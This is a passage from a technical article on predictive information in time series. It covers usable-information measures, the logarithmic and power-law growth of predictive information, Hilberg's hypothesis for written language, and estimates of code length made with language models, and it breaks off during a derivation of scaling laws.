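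Learning the frequencies is difficult because binary observations allow 2¹⁰⁰ possible windows. A number of observations roughly proportional to the square of the number of hidden states would contain enough information to forecast well. But Sharan and colleagues show that, if certain well-studied computational problems are hard, efficient algorithms cannot in general do much better than a table of all these frequencies.

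### Measures for a limited learner

The natural reply is to put the learner's limits into the definition. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, choose a family 𝒱 of forecasting rules that the learner is able to use. The 𝒱-entropy of Y is the shortest average code length that any rule in the family achieves, and *𝒱-information* is the reduction that X brings:

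$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y|X)$$

If the family contains every possible rule, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. For the coin, 100 flips carry 0.27 bits about the next one. A family that can count heads captures all 0.27 bits, while a family that uses only the latest flip captures 0.08. For the generator, a family of fast programs captures almost no information.

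𝒱-information does not obey the data processing inequality, because computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with its subject as the plain text but is useless to a reader until somebody decrypts it. 𝒱-information is also not symmetric between past and future, since it can be easy to compute an output from an input but infeasible to recover the input from the output.

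Usable information can even exceed the predictive information. Suppose the generator's million bits play once and then repeat. A forecaster who stored the first run can predict the second by copying it, which saves a million bits compared with a forecaster who did not. The mutual information between the two runs is still at most 128 bits.

When the family consists of linear forecasts with Gaussian errors of fixed size, 𝒱-information is proportional to R², the share of variance explained. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) uses this version to measure how much a text improves the forecast of a numerical series, by subtracting R² without the text from R² with it. The result depends on the numerical encoding of the text, because a linear forecast can miss information in one encoding that it could use in another.

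Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object that 𝒱-information limits the time a rule takes to run but not the time it takes to find. If an enemy uses one fixed key for every message, the fast programs include a decoder with that key written in, so 𝒱-information counts the messages as readable although nobody knows the key. Finzi and colleagues instead seek, within a time limit, the program that minimises its own length plus the length of the data encoded with it. The program's length is the *epiplexity*, the structure an observer can extract within that limit, and the length of the encoded data is the *time-bounded entropy*. For a generator that stretches a short seed to n bits, they prove that an observer limited to polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length) sees almost n bits of randomness and next to no structure.

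They estimate epiplexity by training a neural network and measuring the area between its loss curve and its final loss, much as the area under the universal learning curve gives S₁. In one experiment, networks had to predict a row of 64 black or white cells after 48 updates by a fixed local rule, starting from a random row. The starting row determines the final one, so by mutual information all three rules tested are perfectly predictable. The networks learned rule 15 quickly, made no progress on rule 30, and improved slowly but steadily on rule 54, which had the highest estimated epiplexity. The estimate of zero for rule 30 is specific to these networks and budgets, since a few lines of ordinary code compute the answer exactly.

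*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that can be computed from just a training log. The score is the sum of the model's losses on each example just before it trains on that example, minus the number of examples times the final model's loss on new data. The best possible learner of the unknown coin would score 2.0 bits after 100 flips, less than 2.74 because it would not yet know the bias exactly. A learner that always predicts 50/50 would score zero on the same flips, and any model trained on random labels also scores zero on average. The score can be negative if training makes a model worse on new data.

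Bialek and colleagues valued predictive information because it can be defined without reference to a class of models. With all of these replacements, however, a stream's value depends on the family of rules, time budget or training algorithm, so a comparison between two streams holds only for the chosen learner.

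## How fast does predictive information grow with more data?

The predictive information of the town's weather stops growing after one observation. For the coin of unknown bias, it grows without limit, like ½ log₂ N. Bialek and colleagues sort time series by this growth and found a class whose predictive information grows faster than any logarithm.

They introduce the classes with a simulation from the physics of magnets. An *Ising chain* is a row of spins, each pointing up or down, and a number J, the coupling, sets how strongly two spins tend to agree. If only neighbours interact, each spin points the same way as the one before it with probability

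$$\frac{e^{J}}{e^{J}+e^{-J}}$$

which is 88% for J = 1, 50% for J = 0 and 12% for J = −1. Writing 1 for up and 0 for down turns the chain into a binary series, with position in place of time.

Bialek and colleagues generated three chains of a billion spins each. In the first, only neighbours interacted, and the coupling J was 1 throughout. In the second, still only neighbours interacted, but the researchers drew a new J every 400,000 spins from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In the third, distant spins interacted too, and the researchers redrew all the couplings every 400,000 spins, with a variance that fell as the inverse square of the distance between the spins. For each chain, they counted how often each possible word of N consecutive spins occurred and computed the block entropy S(N) from these frequencies.

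The three block entropies, plotted against N, are nearly straight lines that differ only in slope. Subtracting the linear part hN leaves S₁(N), which is constant for the first chain, logarithmic for the second and a power of N for the third.

The first chain is the town's weather with a switching probability of 0.12, so its predictive information is 0.47 bits at any length. The second is equivalent to the unknown coin. Each spin agrees with the one before it with a probability set by J, and a longer word gives a better estimate of J. The third chain has many couplings to estimate. Nemenman (2000), in *Information Theory and Learning*, adds that distant couplings are weaker, so they don't interfere with learning the near ones, and that more of them can be learned from longer words.

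The simulation covers only words of up to about 25 spins. Crutchfield and Marzen (2015), in *Signatures of Infinity*, point out that the logarithmic growth in the second chain must stop by N = 400,000, because what an observer has learned about J becomes useless at the next redraw. The growth can continue forever only if the coupling is drawn once and never changed.

### Half a logarithm for each parameter

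Suppose a source has K unknown numbers, written together as α. Someone draws them at the start from a prior distribution 𝒫(α) and then keeps them fixed, and each observation x is an independent draw from a distribution Q(x|α). An observer who does not know α has to average over it:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_N) = \int d^K\!\alpha\; \mathcal P(\alpha)\prod_{i=1}^N Q(x_i|\alpha)$$

Let ᾱ be the true values. Pulling the probability under ᾱ out of the integral gives

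$$P(x_1,\dots,x_N) = \prod_{i=1}^N Q(x_i|\bar\alpha)\times\int d^K\!\alpha\;\mathcal P(\alpha)\,\exp\!\Big[-\sum_{i=1}^N \ln\frac{Q(x_i|\bar\alpha)}{Q(x_i|\alpha)}\Big]$$

The block entropy is the average of −log₂ P. The product in front contributes hN, the noise that remains for someone who knows the parameters. The integral contributes S₁(N). For large N the sum in the exponent approaches N times D(α), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in nats, of the model α from the true one. So

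$$S_1(N) \approx -\big\langle\log_2 Z(N)\big\rangle,\qquad Z(N)=\int d^K\!\alpha\;\mathcal P(\alpha)\,e^{-N D(\alpha)}$$

Z(N) is roughly the share of the prior that still fits after N observations. Close to the truth, D grows as the square of the error in the parameters. The exponential is therefore near 1 only where the error is below about 1/√N, and it is negligible elsewhere. The region that survives has a width of about 1/√N in each of K directions, so its volume shrinks like N^(−K/2), and

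$$S_1(N)\to\frac K2\log_2 N$$

Four times as much data halves the error in every parameter, and each halving is worth one bit.

The prior does not affect the coefficient, as long as it is smooth and gives the true values some weight. It does affect the constant. The fuller formula, which follows from a theorem of Clarke and Barron (1990), is

$$S_1(N)\approx\frac K2\log_2\frac{N}{2\pi e}+H(\alpha)+\tfrac12\big\langle\log_2\det\mathcal F\big\rangle$$

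where H(α) is the entropy of the prior, and 𝓕 is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how steeply D rises around the truth. For the unknown coin, where K = 1, the formula gives 2.72 bits after 100 flips, against an exact 2.74.

The law also covers observations that depend on one another, provided that the correlations left over once α is known add only a constant to the entropy. Bialek and colleagues argued this for general processes. *How Patterns Dictate Learnability in Sequential Data* (Morawski, Després and Rehm, 2025) proves a version for stationary, weakly dependent data and tests it on a rerun of the second spin chain with 10 million spins. Since the universal learning curve should fall as K/(2N) in nats, multiplying it by 2N should return K. With a new coupling every 10,000 spins, a past of ten spins gave 0.96, close to the correct value of 1. With one coupling for the whole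 chain, it gave 0.07, because a single chain with a single coupling looks like a process with nothing unknown. The 0.96 is closer to 1 than the theory guarantees, and part of the agreement is probably luck, since the exact learning curve of the unknown coin gives only 0.77 after ten flips.

Crutchfield and Marzen reach the logarithm by a shorter route, which also covers a future of finite length. After N observations, the remaining uncertainty about the parameters is −(K/2) log₂ N plus a constant. (It can be negative because α is continuous.) The past reduces the uncertainty by (K/2) log₂ N, the future by (K/2) log₂ N′, and the two together by (K/2) log₂(N+N′). The information they have in common is the sum of the first two minus the third:

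$$I_{pred}(N,N')\approx\frac K2\log_2\frac{N N'}{N+N'}$$

For a model with K parameters, predictive information is K/2 bits lower when the past and future windows are the same length than when the future is endless. A coin with unknown bias has one parameter, so the difference is about half a bit. Its first 100 flips carry 2.25 bits about the next 100 and 2.74 bits about all later flips.

### Description length

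Statisticians already knew the expression (K/2) log₂ N as roughly the number of bits needed to encode a model's parameters. Fitting a model to data is a way of compressing the data, and the compressed message has to contain both the parameters and the data's deviations from the model's predictions. Under the principle of *minimum description length*, which Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 onwards, statisticians choose the model that makes the whole message shortest.

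N observations determine a parameter only to within about 1/√N, so digits beyond that precision add nothing useful. Writing the parameter to that precision takes about ½ log₂ N binary digits, and K parameters take K times as many. Rissanen (1984) and Clarke and Barron (1990) proved that, to leading order, the best possible code needs this length.

For example, a parabola has one more parameter than a straight line. With 100 data points, describing the extra parameter takes 3.3 bits, so the parabola is worth using only if it shortens the description of the data's deviations from the curve by more than that. With 10,000 points, the extra parameter takes 6.6 bits. Hirotugu Akaike's earlier criterion, from 1974, applies the same penalty per parameter regardless of the number of data points, which Bialek and colleagues interpret as writing each parameter to a fixed precision.

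The two theories give the same number but apply it differently. Rissanen's method picks a model for one data set, while predictive information is a property of the source. It needs no separate penalty for complexity, because averaging over the prior already penalizes a model with many parameters for the values that turn out wrong.

### Counting the models near the truth

In the derivation above, the number of parameters mattered only because it determined how much of the prior lies close to the truth. Bialek and colleagues make this the general rule. They define a density ρ(D), the amount of prior probability at divergence D from the true model, and write

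$$Z(N)=\int dD\;\rho(D)\,e^{-ND}$$

In statistical physics, D would be the energy and N the inverse temperature, so collecting data is like cooling a system until only its low-energy states matter.

With K ordinary parameters, the models within divergence D of the truth fill a K-dimensional ball of radius about √D. Its volume grows as D^(K/2), so the density ρ(D) grows as D^((K−2)/2), and the integral again shrinks as N^(−K/2). The exponent depends on how many parameters change the model independently, which can be fewer than the number in its formula. If two parameters enter only through their sum, for example, the ball has one dimension fewer and the predictive information grows more slowly with N.

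If there are infinitely many parameters, the density near the truth can vanish faster than any power of D. Bialek and colleagues take the form

$$\rho(D)\approx A\,e^{-B/D^{\mu}},\qquad \mu>0$$

The integrand then contains exp[−(B/D^μ + ND)]. Very close models contribute little because they are rare, and distant ones contribute little because they fit badly. The largest contribution comes from the divergence at which the sum in the brackets is smallest, which is

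$$D^*=\Big(\frac{\mu B}{N}\Big)^{1/(\mu+1)}$$

Putting D* back into the sum makes both terms proportional to the same power of N, so

$$S_1(N)\propto N^{\mu/(\mu+1)}$$

| Growth of S₁(N) | Prior near the truth | Effect of four times the data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | The truth itself has a finite share, or nothing is unknown | None, in the long run | Bag of two coins |
| (K/2) log₂ N | Density goes as D^((K−2)/2) | Adds K bits | Unknown coin, K = 1 |
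| N^(μ/(μ+1)) | Density goes as exp(−B/D^μ) | Multiplies by 4^(μ/(μ+1)) | Smooth curve, μ = 1 |

### Learning a smooth curve

Suppose someone has to learn the probability density of a quantity x, such as the height of people in a city, without assuming that it is a bell curve or any other named shape. The only assumption is that the density is reasonably smooth. Bialek and colleagues write it as Q(x) = e^(−φ(x))/l₀, where l₀ is a constant, and give each function φ a prior probability that falls with its total squared slope:

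$$\mathcal P[\phi]\propto\exp\Big[-\frac l2\int dx\Big(\frac{d\phi}{dx}\Big)^2\Big]$$

A larger l makes wiggly densities less likely. Using methods from quantum field theory, they find a density of models of the exponential form with μ = 1. If x lies in a range of length L, the predictive information is approximately

$$S_1(N)\approx\frac{1}{2\ln2}\sqrt{\frac{NL}{l}}\ \text{bits}$$

The square root can be interpreted as a number of histogram bins, because learning the density this way is nearly equivalent to drawing a histogram whose bins narrow as data arrive. A bin near x is about √(l/(NQ(x))) wide, so a roughly even density on a range of length L has about √(NL/l) bins, and the formula gives 0.72 bits of predictive information per bin. If L is ten times l, 1,000 observations give 100 bins and 72 bits, and 4,000 give 200 bins and 144 bits.

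When the number of bins K grows in proportion to √N, predictive information also grows in proportion to √N. The Nth observation contributes about K/(2N) nats, and these contributions add up to a multiple of √N. Putting this K into the logarithmic law would give growth like √N log N, which is too fast because the newest bins have received data from only the most recent observations.

The answer depends on the smoothness scale l, which has to be chosen. Nemenman's simulations show that l can be chosen from the data, since the Bayesian average penalises scales that allow too much detail. Bialek and colleagues expect the power to differ for other kinds of smoothness, being smaller for smoother curves and larger in more dimensions, but they did not calculate these cases.

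A source with power-law growth always overtakes one with K parameters, but this can take a lot of data. Suppose one source has S₁(N) = √N and another has 1,000 parameters, so that its S₁(N) is about 500 log₂ N. There is less to learn about the first until N reaches about 190 million. Bialek and colleagues suggest that brains work below such a crossover. They estimate that a patch of visual cortex used in recognising objects has 5 billion synapses, while ten years of waking life, at three eye movements a second, provide only about a billion examples. The number of synapses would then be a poor guide to how much there is to learn, and success would depend on good prior assumptions. The estimate treats every synapse as a free parameter and every glance as one example, so it is only a rough plausibility argument.

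### A power law with a proof

Dębowski (2011), in *Mixing, Ergodic, and Nonergodic Processes with Rapidly Growing Information between Blocks*, constructs sources, motivated by language, whose predictive information he can prove grows as a power law. One of these, the *Santa Fe process*, is a stream of statements about an endless list of facts. Each fact is the result of a fair coin toss and never changes. Each statement names a fact by its number k and gives the result. The number k comes up with probability proportional to k^(−1/β), for some β between 0 and 1, so low numbers come up often and high numbers rarely.

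A past stretch of the text helps with a future stretch only through facts that occur in both. The mutual information between two neighbouring blocks of n statements is therefore the expected number of facts that both blocks mention:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\big(1-(1-p_k)^n\big)^2$$

where p_k is the probability that a statement concerns fact k. A common fact appears in both blocks almost surely and counts as one bit, while a very rare one contributes nearly nothing. As n grows, more facts become common enough to count, and the sum grows as n^β. For β = ½ it approaches 0.81√n, so 10,000 statements carry about 81 bits about the next 10,000. Hilberg's reanalysis of Shannon's guessing experiments made written language a candidate for the same kind of growth.

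Some sources fit none of the three classes. Marzen and Crutchfield (2015), in *Statistical Signatures of Structural Organization*, study events separated by independent random waiting times, where the chance of waiting longer than t falls as t^(−a). At a = 1 the predictive information grows as log log N, slower than any other divergence then known, and it is finite at every other value of a. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) proposes growth as a power of the logarithm and finds it compatible with higher-order entropies of text at measurable lengths.

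These results assume that the series is stationary. *Information Theory of Random Composition Trees* (2026) analyses a random model that builds a text by repeatedly splitting it into parts. When each split makes at most 13 parts, the subextensive entropy S₁(N) is negative and its magnitude grows logarithmically with N. Mutual information cannot be negative, so for such a text S₁(N) does not measure the information the past contains about the future.

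### When there is too much to learn

A larger μ means a richer class of models and a faster-growing S₁(N). As μ goes to infinity, the exponent μ/(μ+1) approaches 1 and S₁(N) becomes proportional to N. At that point it is no longer subextensive. It merges with the noise term hN and cancels out of the predictive information, so a class that is too rich leaves nothing to learn. In the histogram picture, the number of bins grows as fast as the number of observations, and no bin ever collects enough data to show anything. The extreme case is a source that uses a new coin of unknown bias for every toss. It has endless parameters, and its past is useless. (The shorter companion paper by Bialek and colleagues puts this limit at μ → 1, which must be a slip, because the exponent there is only ½.)

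A class with only one parameter can also be hard to learn. Learning theorists measure the richness of a class by its *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. For a family of yes-or-no rules, it is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. The rules "x is greater than α" can label a single point either way, but none of them labels the smaller of two points yes and the larger no, so their VC dimension is 1. The rules "sin(αx) is positive" also have one parameter, but their VC dimension is infinite, because for any number of points at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, some large α produces any given pattern of labels.

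Bialek and colleagues turn this into a problem of learning a density. The variable x lies between 0 and 2π and has a density proportional to exp(−sin αx), where the unknown α is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some large α_max. With few observations, some wrong, very large α will put peaks of the density near almost all the data points and fit better than the true α. The logarithmic law assumed that the average log-ratio in the exponent was close to its expected value D. Here that is false for some α until the data have ruled out all the accidental fits, and only then does predictive information grow like ½ log₂ N.

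The number of observations needed before the growth law holds depends on the prior over α. Each observation carries about 0.30 bits about α. With α_max at a million, there are several million distinguishable waves, so it takes roughly 70 observations to single one out. With α_max at a trillion, it takes about twice as many, and a wide enough prior can delay the law beyond any fixed N. If the VC dimension is finite, the law holds once N is much larger than that dimension.

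Bialek and colleagues call the predictive information small during the wait, which is true for the next few observations because they look evenly spread over the range whatever came before. But the past's information about an endless future, which would reveal α, grows by 0.30 bits at every step. A forecaster has to collect nearly all of this information before any of it helps, and then the forecasts improve suddenly, in what Bialek and colleagues call an "aha!" phenomenon.

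### Unknown parameters or long-range correlations

Predictive information can also grow without limit when every parameter is known. This happens if correlations in the series reach far enough back that the distant past keeps improving the forecast. Physicists find such correlations at *critical points*, where a material is about to change from one phase to another.

Tchernookov and Nemenman (2012), in *Predictive information in a nonequilibrium critical model*, calculated predictive information for a quantity that relaxes over time under random kicks. The kicks weaken as the quantity approaches zero, so if it gets there it stays. At the critical value of a control parameter, the information that a past of duration T carries about the future grows as log T. Away from that value it levels off. The growth comes from the ageing of this nonstationary process, whose later values crowd ever closer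 to zero. The model has no hidden constants to learn.

Suppose that a process has K unknown parameters, and that the correlations left over once they are known contribute another (K*/2) log₂ N. Bialek and colleagues show that the total is then

$$S_1(N)\to\frac{K+K^*}{2}\log_2 N$$

so the growth rate gives the sum and nothing about its parts. They think that it has to be so. In a chain of spins with long-range interactions, close to the point where it becomes magnetic, one can describe each spin as feeling all the others. One can also say that every spin feels a single average field, the same along the whole chain, whose value an observer has to learn. In some cases the two descriptions are exactly equivalent, although the first has no unknown parameter and the second has one.

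Crutchfield and Marzen object to calling the logarithm a universal sign of learning. They split the predictive information in two, with Θ standing for the parameters:

$$I(\text{past};\text{future})=I(\text{past};\text{future}\,|\,\Theta)+I(\text{past};\text{future};\Theta)$$

The first term is the information the past gives about the future when the parameters are already known, and the second is the information about the parameters that past and future share. For a coin of unknown bias, all the growth comes from the second term, but at a critical point all of it can come from the first. Comparing many long records would distinguish the two cases, because the share of heads settles at a different value for each newly drawn coin, while the long-run averages of a stationary critical process are the same in every record.

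Dębowski altered the Santa Fe process so that its facts occasionally change. Predictive information still grows as n^β, provided that a fact changes no more often than the text mentions it. The altered process has no permanent parameters, and its distant past eventually loses all influence. The growth rate is therefore a good measure of how much there is to know for a forecast, but it isn't reliable evidence of the mechanism that produced the growth.

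### Is this the only measure of complexity?

Shannon showed that entropy is the only measure of uncertainty that meets his requirements. Bialek and colleagues argue that a similar proof identifies the part of S₁(N) that grows without limit as the measure of a time series' complexity, and they call this a "conclusive answer". They adopt Shannon's requirements, which lead to the block entropy S(N), and then add two conditions that remove parts of it. Like entropy, their measure is an average over everything the source can produce.

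Their companion paper illustrates both with a meter that records the speed of a turbulent fluid. The complexity of the flow should not depend on the scale printed on the dial. For a continuous signal, changing the scale alters the extensive term hN but not the subextensive part, so a measure of complexity must exclude hN. The complexity also should not depend on the inertia of the needle, which blends each reading with the ones just before it. Such blending can change a constant term. For example, the Gaussian process with a correlation of 0.9 has 1.20 bits of predictive information, but subtracting 0.9 times the previous value from each value leaves pure noise, which has zero. Terms that grow without limit remain after blending, as long as the blending reaches back only a short way and the signal at each moment has finitely many dimensions.

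Polymer physics gives the argument some support. A common model treats a polymer as a random path on a lattice, and the number of paths with N steps is about A N^γ z^N. The logarithm of this number has an extensive term N log z, a constant log A, and a term γ log N that grows more slowly than N. A and z depend on the lattice, and only γ is the same for all lattices.

Still, the proof is weaker than Shannon's. One of Shannon's requirements is that the measure must grow with the number of equally likely signals. N tosses of a fair coin can produce 2^N equally likely signals, but the final measure is zero for every N. Shannon's requirements pick out the whole entropy, and the part that Bialek and colleagues keep no longer meets them. Their argument does show that if complexity must be a part of the block entropy and must not depend on the instrument, the growing part is the only candidate.

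The second condition also has a drawback, because it ranks all processes with finite excess entropy equally. A pattern that repeats every million symbols carries about 20 bits, but it ranks the same as one that repeats every two. Researchers who study such processes keep the constant. *Entangled criticality and irreversibility in random Markov dynamics* (2026), for example, compares random Markov chains by their finite predictive information, which it describes as a single-number summary of structure that does not vary with scale.

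Several rival measures of complexity have simpler flaws. Seth Lloyd and Heinz Pagels proposed "thermodynamic depth", the entropy of the sequences of states that lead to the present one, but it keeps part of the extensive term and so counts some randomness as complexity. Other proposals are functions of the entropy rate alone that are zero for perfect order and perfect disorder and positive in between. Feldman and Crutchfield objected in 1998 that these measure only disorder. For example, the town's weather and the bag of two coins both have an entropy rate of 0.47 bits, so any such function gives them the same score, although their excess entropies are 0.53 bits and 1 bit.

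The strongest alternative to predictive information is *statistical complexity*, the entropy of the causal states, which are classes of pasts that give the same forecast. It measures the memory that a perfect forecaster needs, and it is never smaller than the predictive information. The two are equal for a repeating pattern. Marzen and Crutchfield note that for many processes with hidden states, the predictive information is finite while the statistical complexity is infinite. For the waiting-time process, the statistical complexity is infinite for every a up to 1, but the predictive information is infinite only at a = 1.

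For a coin of unknown bias, the number of heads is an exact summary of the past, but its entropy is larger than the predictive information. After 100 flips, the entropy is 6.7 bits and the predictive information is 2.74 bits. As the number of flips N grows, the entropy increases like log₂ N and the predictive information like ½ log₂ N. The count includes chance variation in the sample as well as information about the bias. This contradicts the claim by Bialek and colleagues, in the companion paper, that the two measures coincide whenever an exact summary of the past exists.

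Crutchfield and Marzen raise the opposite objection to the measure, arguing that a system most physicists would call complex has only finite predictive information. They follow one spin in a two-dimensional magnet at its critical temperature. Its correlations with its own past fade very slowly, yet they bound its predictive information at 1 + log₂ 5, or about 3.3 bits. They reason that once the present spin and the sum of its four neighbours, which can take five values, are known, the past gives no further information about the future. This is true for the next step, but the spin two steps ahead depends on how its neighbours have changed in the meantime. That depends on their own neighbours, and the spin's earlier past carries information about those too. The bound therefore does not follow for longer futures, and the example does not yet count against the measure.

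## How much predictive information does written language hold?

The case for power-law growth in written language began with Claude Shannon's 1951 paper on printed English, in which he gave people a stretch of text and had them guess the next letter until they got it right. *Prediction by partial matching* and language models, which came decades later, also predict what comes next from the preceding text.

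In Shannon's guessing game, a subject guesses the next letter of a text until correct. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* reproduces the counts for one typical subject who, given the preceding 100 letters, was right on the first guess 80 times in 100 and on the second guess 7 times. If each letter is replaced with the number of guesses it took, a perfect copy of the guesser could recover the text by making the same guesses, so the numbers carry as much information as the letters. Their entropy, taken one number at a time, is therefore an upper bound on the uncertainty of the next letter. For this subject it is 1.24 bits. The lower bound, 0.65 bits, is what the entropy would be if the letters still possible were always equally likely. Shannon concluded that English has an entropy of about one bit per letter, compared with 4.75 bits for 27 equally likely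 symbols (the letters and the space). He added that structure across paragraphs and chapters could lower the figure further.

Shannon thought the results levelled off at around 100 letters. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg, a German telecommunications engineer, replotted them and saw the code length still falling as 1/√N, where N is the number of letters already seen. If it kept falling this way, the entropy rate of English would be zero. *Hilberg's hypothesis* now usually means the weaker claim that the gap between the code length and its limit h shrinks as a power of N, whatever the value of h. In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Dębowski (2025) calls Hilberg's evidence meagre because it stopped at 100 letters.

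Suppose the universal learning curve falls as N^(−0.2). Adding up the extra bits gives

$$\Lambda(N)\approx c\,N^{-0.2}\quad\Rightarrow\quad S_1(N)\approx\frac{c}{0.8}\,N^{0.8}$$

Ten times as much text then holds 6.3 (10^0.8) times as much predictive information. The extra bits per character fall by only 37%, and halving them takes 32 times as much text. For the coin of unknown bias, ten times as many flips add just 1.7 bits of predictive information.

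The exponent 0.8 comes from prediction by partial matching, a compression method that predicts each character from what followed similar contexts earlier in the file. Dębowski reports that the method gives about the same value for languages with alphabetic and ideographic scripts, on corpora of billions of tokens. This kind of compressor starts with no data about the language, so part of what it learns from an English text is English itself, which a reader of English already knows.

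### Code lengths from language models

A trained language model is in the position of that reader, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Scheibner and colleagues used four models: OLMo 2, Llama 3.2, Qwen3, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model that they trained themselves on less than a hundredth of the usual data. They ran the models on nine collections of text, including web pages, Wikipedia, BBC news, stories and poetry, with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, or nearly 20,000 characters. For each context length, they averaged the code length of the token that came next.

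With 100 characters of context, the code lengths for web pages lie within Shannon's bounds. They are still falling at about 10,000 characters, but much more slowly than Hilberg's 1/√N. Three of the four models agree almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. Code lengths for poetry are longer and seem to level off.

The average code length falls for two reasons, which contribute about equally. As the context grows, the model predicts a growing share of tokens with near certainty, and the rest also become slightly easier to predict. In the model that Scheibner and colleagues trained themselves, code lengths at short contexts came close to their final values early in training, while those at long contexts kept falling slowly until the end.

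The researchers also looked for long-range structure without a model, by counting how often each pair of characters occurs d places apart. On web pages, the mutual information between two such characters falls roughly as d^(−0.12), so it drops by only about a quarter when the distance grows tenfold. On Wikipedia it is smaller, and it drops more abruptly beyond 1,000 characters. These values are tiny, but the estimates use about a billion samples, so the sampling error is even smaller.

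Distant parts of a sequence can be correlated even if neither depends directly on the other. In the invented town, the weather is correlated across ten days although each day depends only on the day before, and the code length stops falling once the predictor has seen one previous day. A code length that still falls at 10,000 characters of context is stronger evidence of long-range dependence than correlation is, because it means that distant text improves prediction even when all the text in between is known.

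### Why the code length is only an upper bound

A model's average code length exceeds l(N), the code length of a perfect predictor, by the model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities. Nobody can measure this excess separately, and it may change with N. The four models disagree noticeably below 100 characters, so at least some of them have an excess there. If that excess shrinks as context grows, it would make the curve look steeper than the true one. Models learn long-range structure late in training, so they may also miss some of it at large N, which would hide part of the true decline.

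Predictive information is the sum of the differences l(N) − h. A model gives only upper bounds on l(N) and h, and the difference between two upper bounds can be larger or smaller than the true difference.

The agreement between models is only limited reassurance, since they learned from similar text. Another check compares a model's average code length with the average entropy of its forecasts, which would be equal if its probabilities were right. The two match closely at long contexts for three of the models. Qwen3 is systematically overconfident, with code lengths that exceed the entropy of its forecasts.

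Each sample of web text starts within about 100 characters of the beginning of its document, so a longer context always means a later position, and some of the fall in code length could come from later passages being easier to predict. This is less of a problem for Wikipedia, because Scheibner and colleagues cut long articles into several samples, and its code length still falls. They leave open whether the plateau for poetry is a property of poems or a result of the models having seen fewer of them in training.

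### Topics, grammars and the missing floor

Scheibner and colleagues describe how a continuing fall could arise without direct dependence between characters thousands of places apart. A hidden variable, such as the topic, stays the same throughout a text and influences every passage. Each sentence is then evidence about the topic, just as each toss is evidence about the coin drawn from the bag.

The slow decline in code length is hard to explain. With a fixed number of hidden quantities, the learning curve falls as 1/N, so it would lose nine tenths of its height between 1,000 and 10,000 characters and the code length would soon look flat. A slow decline requires that there always be more hidden quantities to learn as the text goes on. Scheibner and colleagues add that, without a plateau, the text must carry less than half a bit per character for someone who knows the hidden variable exactly.

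De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, finds such a supply in grammar. In this model a language is a large set of random rules. Some replace one hidden symbol with two others, much as a sentence divides into a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and others turn a hidden symbol into a word. Each document uses its own version of the grammar, with some rules switched on and others off. A reader learns the position of a switch, worth one bit, when the document first uses that rule. If K tokens use p(K) different rules, the code length per character is

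$$L=L_\infty+\frac{p(K+1)-p(K)}{\text{characters per token}}$$

Common rules turn up early and rare ones trickle in, so p(K) keeps growing, ever more slowly.

De Giuli fitted this formula to the curves of Scheibner and colleagues, and it follows them very closely over most of the range. But the test is weak, because each fit had three adjustable parameters, and De Giuli read the data off the published graphs and adjusted some of the fits by hand. For Llama and Qwen3, the measured code length keeps falling over the last fivefold increase in context, while the fitted curve flattens. The fits also imply a grammar of only 53 to 139 hidden symbols, whereas De Giuli's analysis of word frequencies suggests about 10,000. The two estimates agree if learning about a rule is worth a twentieth of a bit instead of a whole bit.

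The amount of predictive information depends on the fits' floor L∞, which is between 0.69 and 0.84 bits per character for prose and 1.20 for poetry. For OLMo 2 on web pages, the floor is 0.72, and the rest of the fit gives roughly 240 bits of information about the grammar in 10,000 characters. Spelling and other short-range regularities bring the total to a few hundred bits. If the floor is really zero, as in Hilberg's original reading, none of the text is noise, and all of its more than 7,000 bits are predictive. The measurements are compatible with answers that differ by more than a factor of ten because no one has extended the curve far enough to see what value it approaches.

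The growth rate is just as uncertain. In De Giuli's fits, predictive information grows as a power of N with an exponent between 0.09 and 0.36, compared with 0.8 for the compressor. Ten times as much text holds 2.3 times as much predictive information if the exponent is 0.36, and 6.3 times as much if it is 0.8. Part of the gap probably arises because the compressor has to learn English from the text, whereas a trained model has already learned it.

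In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) try to explain why the entropy rate of text has the value it does. They had a language model divide a text into at most K meaningful chunks, then divide each chunk again, until only single tokens remained. They then compared the sizes of the chunks with those from random division. The K that fitted best was 2 for children's stories written by AI, 3 for those written by people, 4 for fiction and 6 for modern poetry. Random division with K = 4 has an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token, close to a language model's average code length of 2.56 on 925 stories from Reddit. The entropy rates for the other genres follow the same order as K. The agreement is odd, however, because many texts with different words could share one division. The entropy of the divisions also grows in proportion to the length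 of the text, so the theory concerns the entropy rate and does not explain why the entropy per token approaches it slowly.

### From word counts to training curves

Since 2020, AI developers have planned their training runs with *neural scaling laws*, which describe how a language model's loss on new text falls as a power of the amount of training data, the number of parameters or the amount of computation. The law for data looks like a universal learning curve. If the training text is the past and the test text is the future of the same stationary process, the best possible learner has a loss of l(t) after t tokens. Its excess loss over the entropy rate h, l(t) − h, falls as t^(−0.2) if predictive information grows as t^0.8.

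Dębowski derives the scaling law from the much older *Zipf's law*, under which the kth most common word in a text has a frequency proportional to a power of 1/k. Zipf's law leads to *Heaps' law*, that the number of different words grows as a power of the text's length. He then derives Hilberg's hypothesis from Heaps' law, and the scaling law from Hilberg's hypothesis.

All the steps are easy to follow in the Santa Fe process, the stream of statements about coin-toss facts. With β = 0.8, fact k comes up with probability proportional to k^(−1.25):

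1. After t statements, a fact has probably come up if its probability is above 1/t, which is true of roughly the first t^0.8 facts. The number of different facts mentioned therefore grows as t^0.8.
2. Each new fact costs one extra bit, so the predictive information grows at the same rate.
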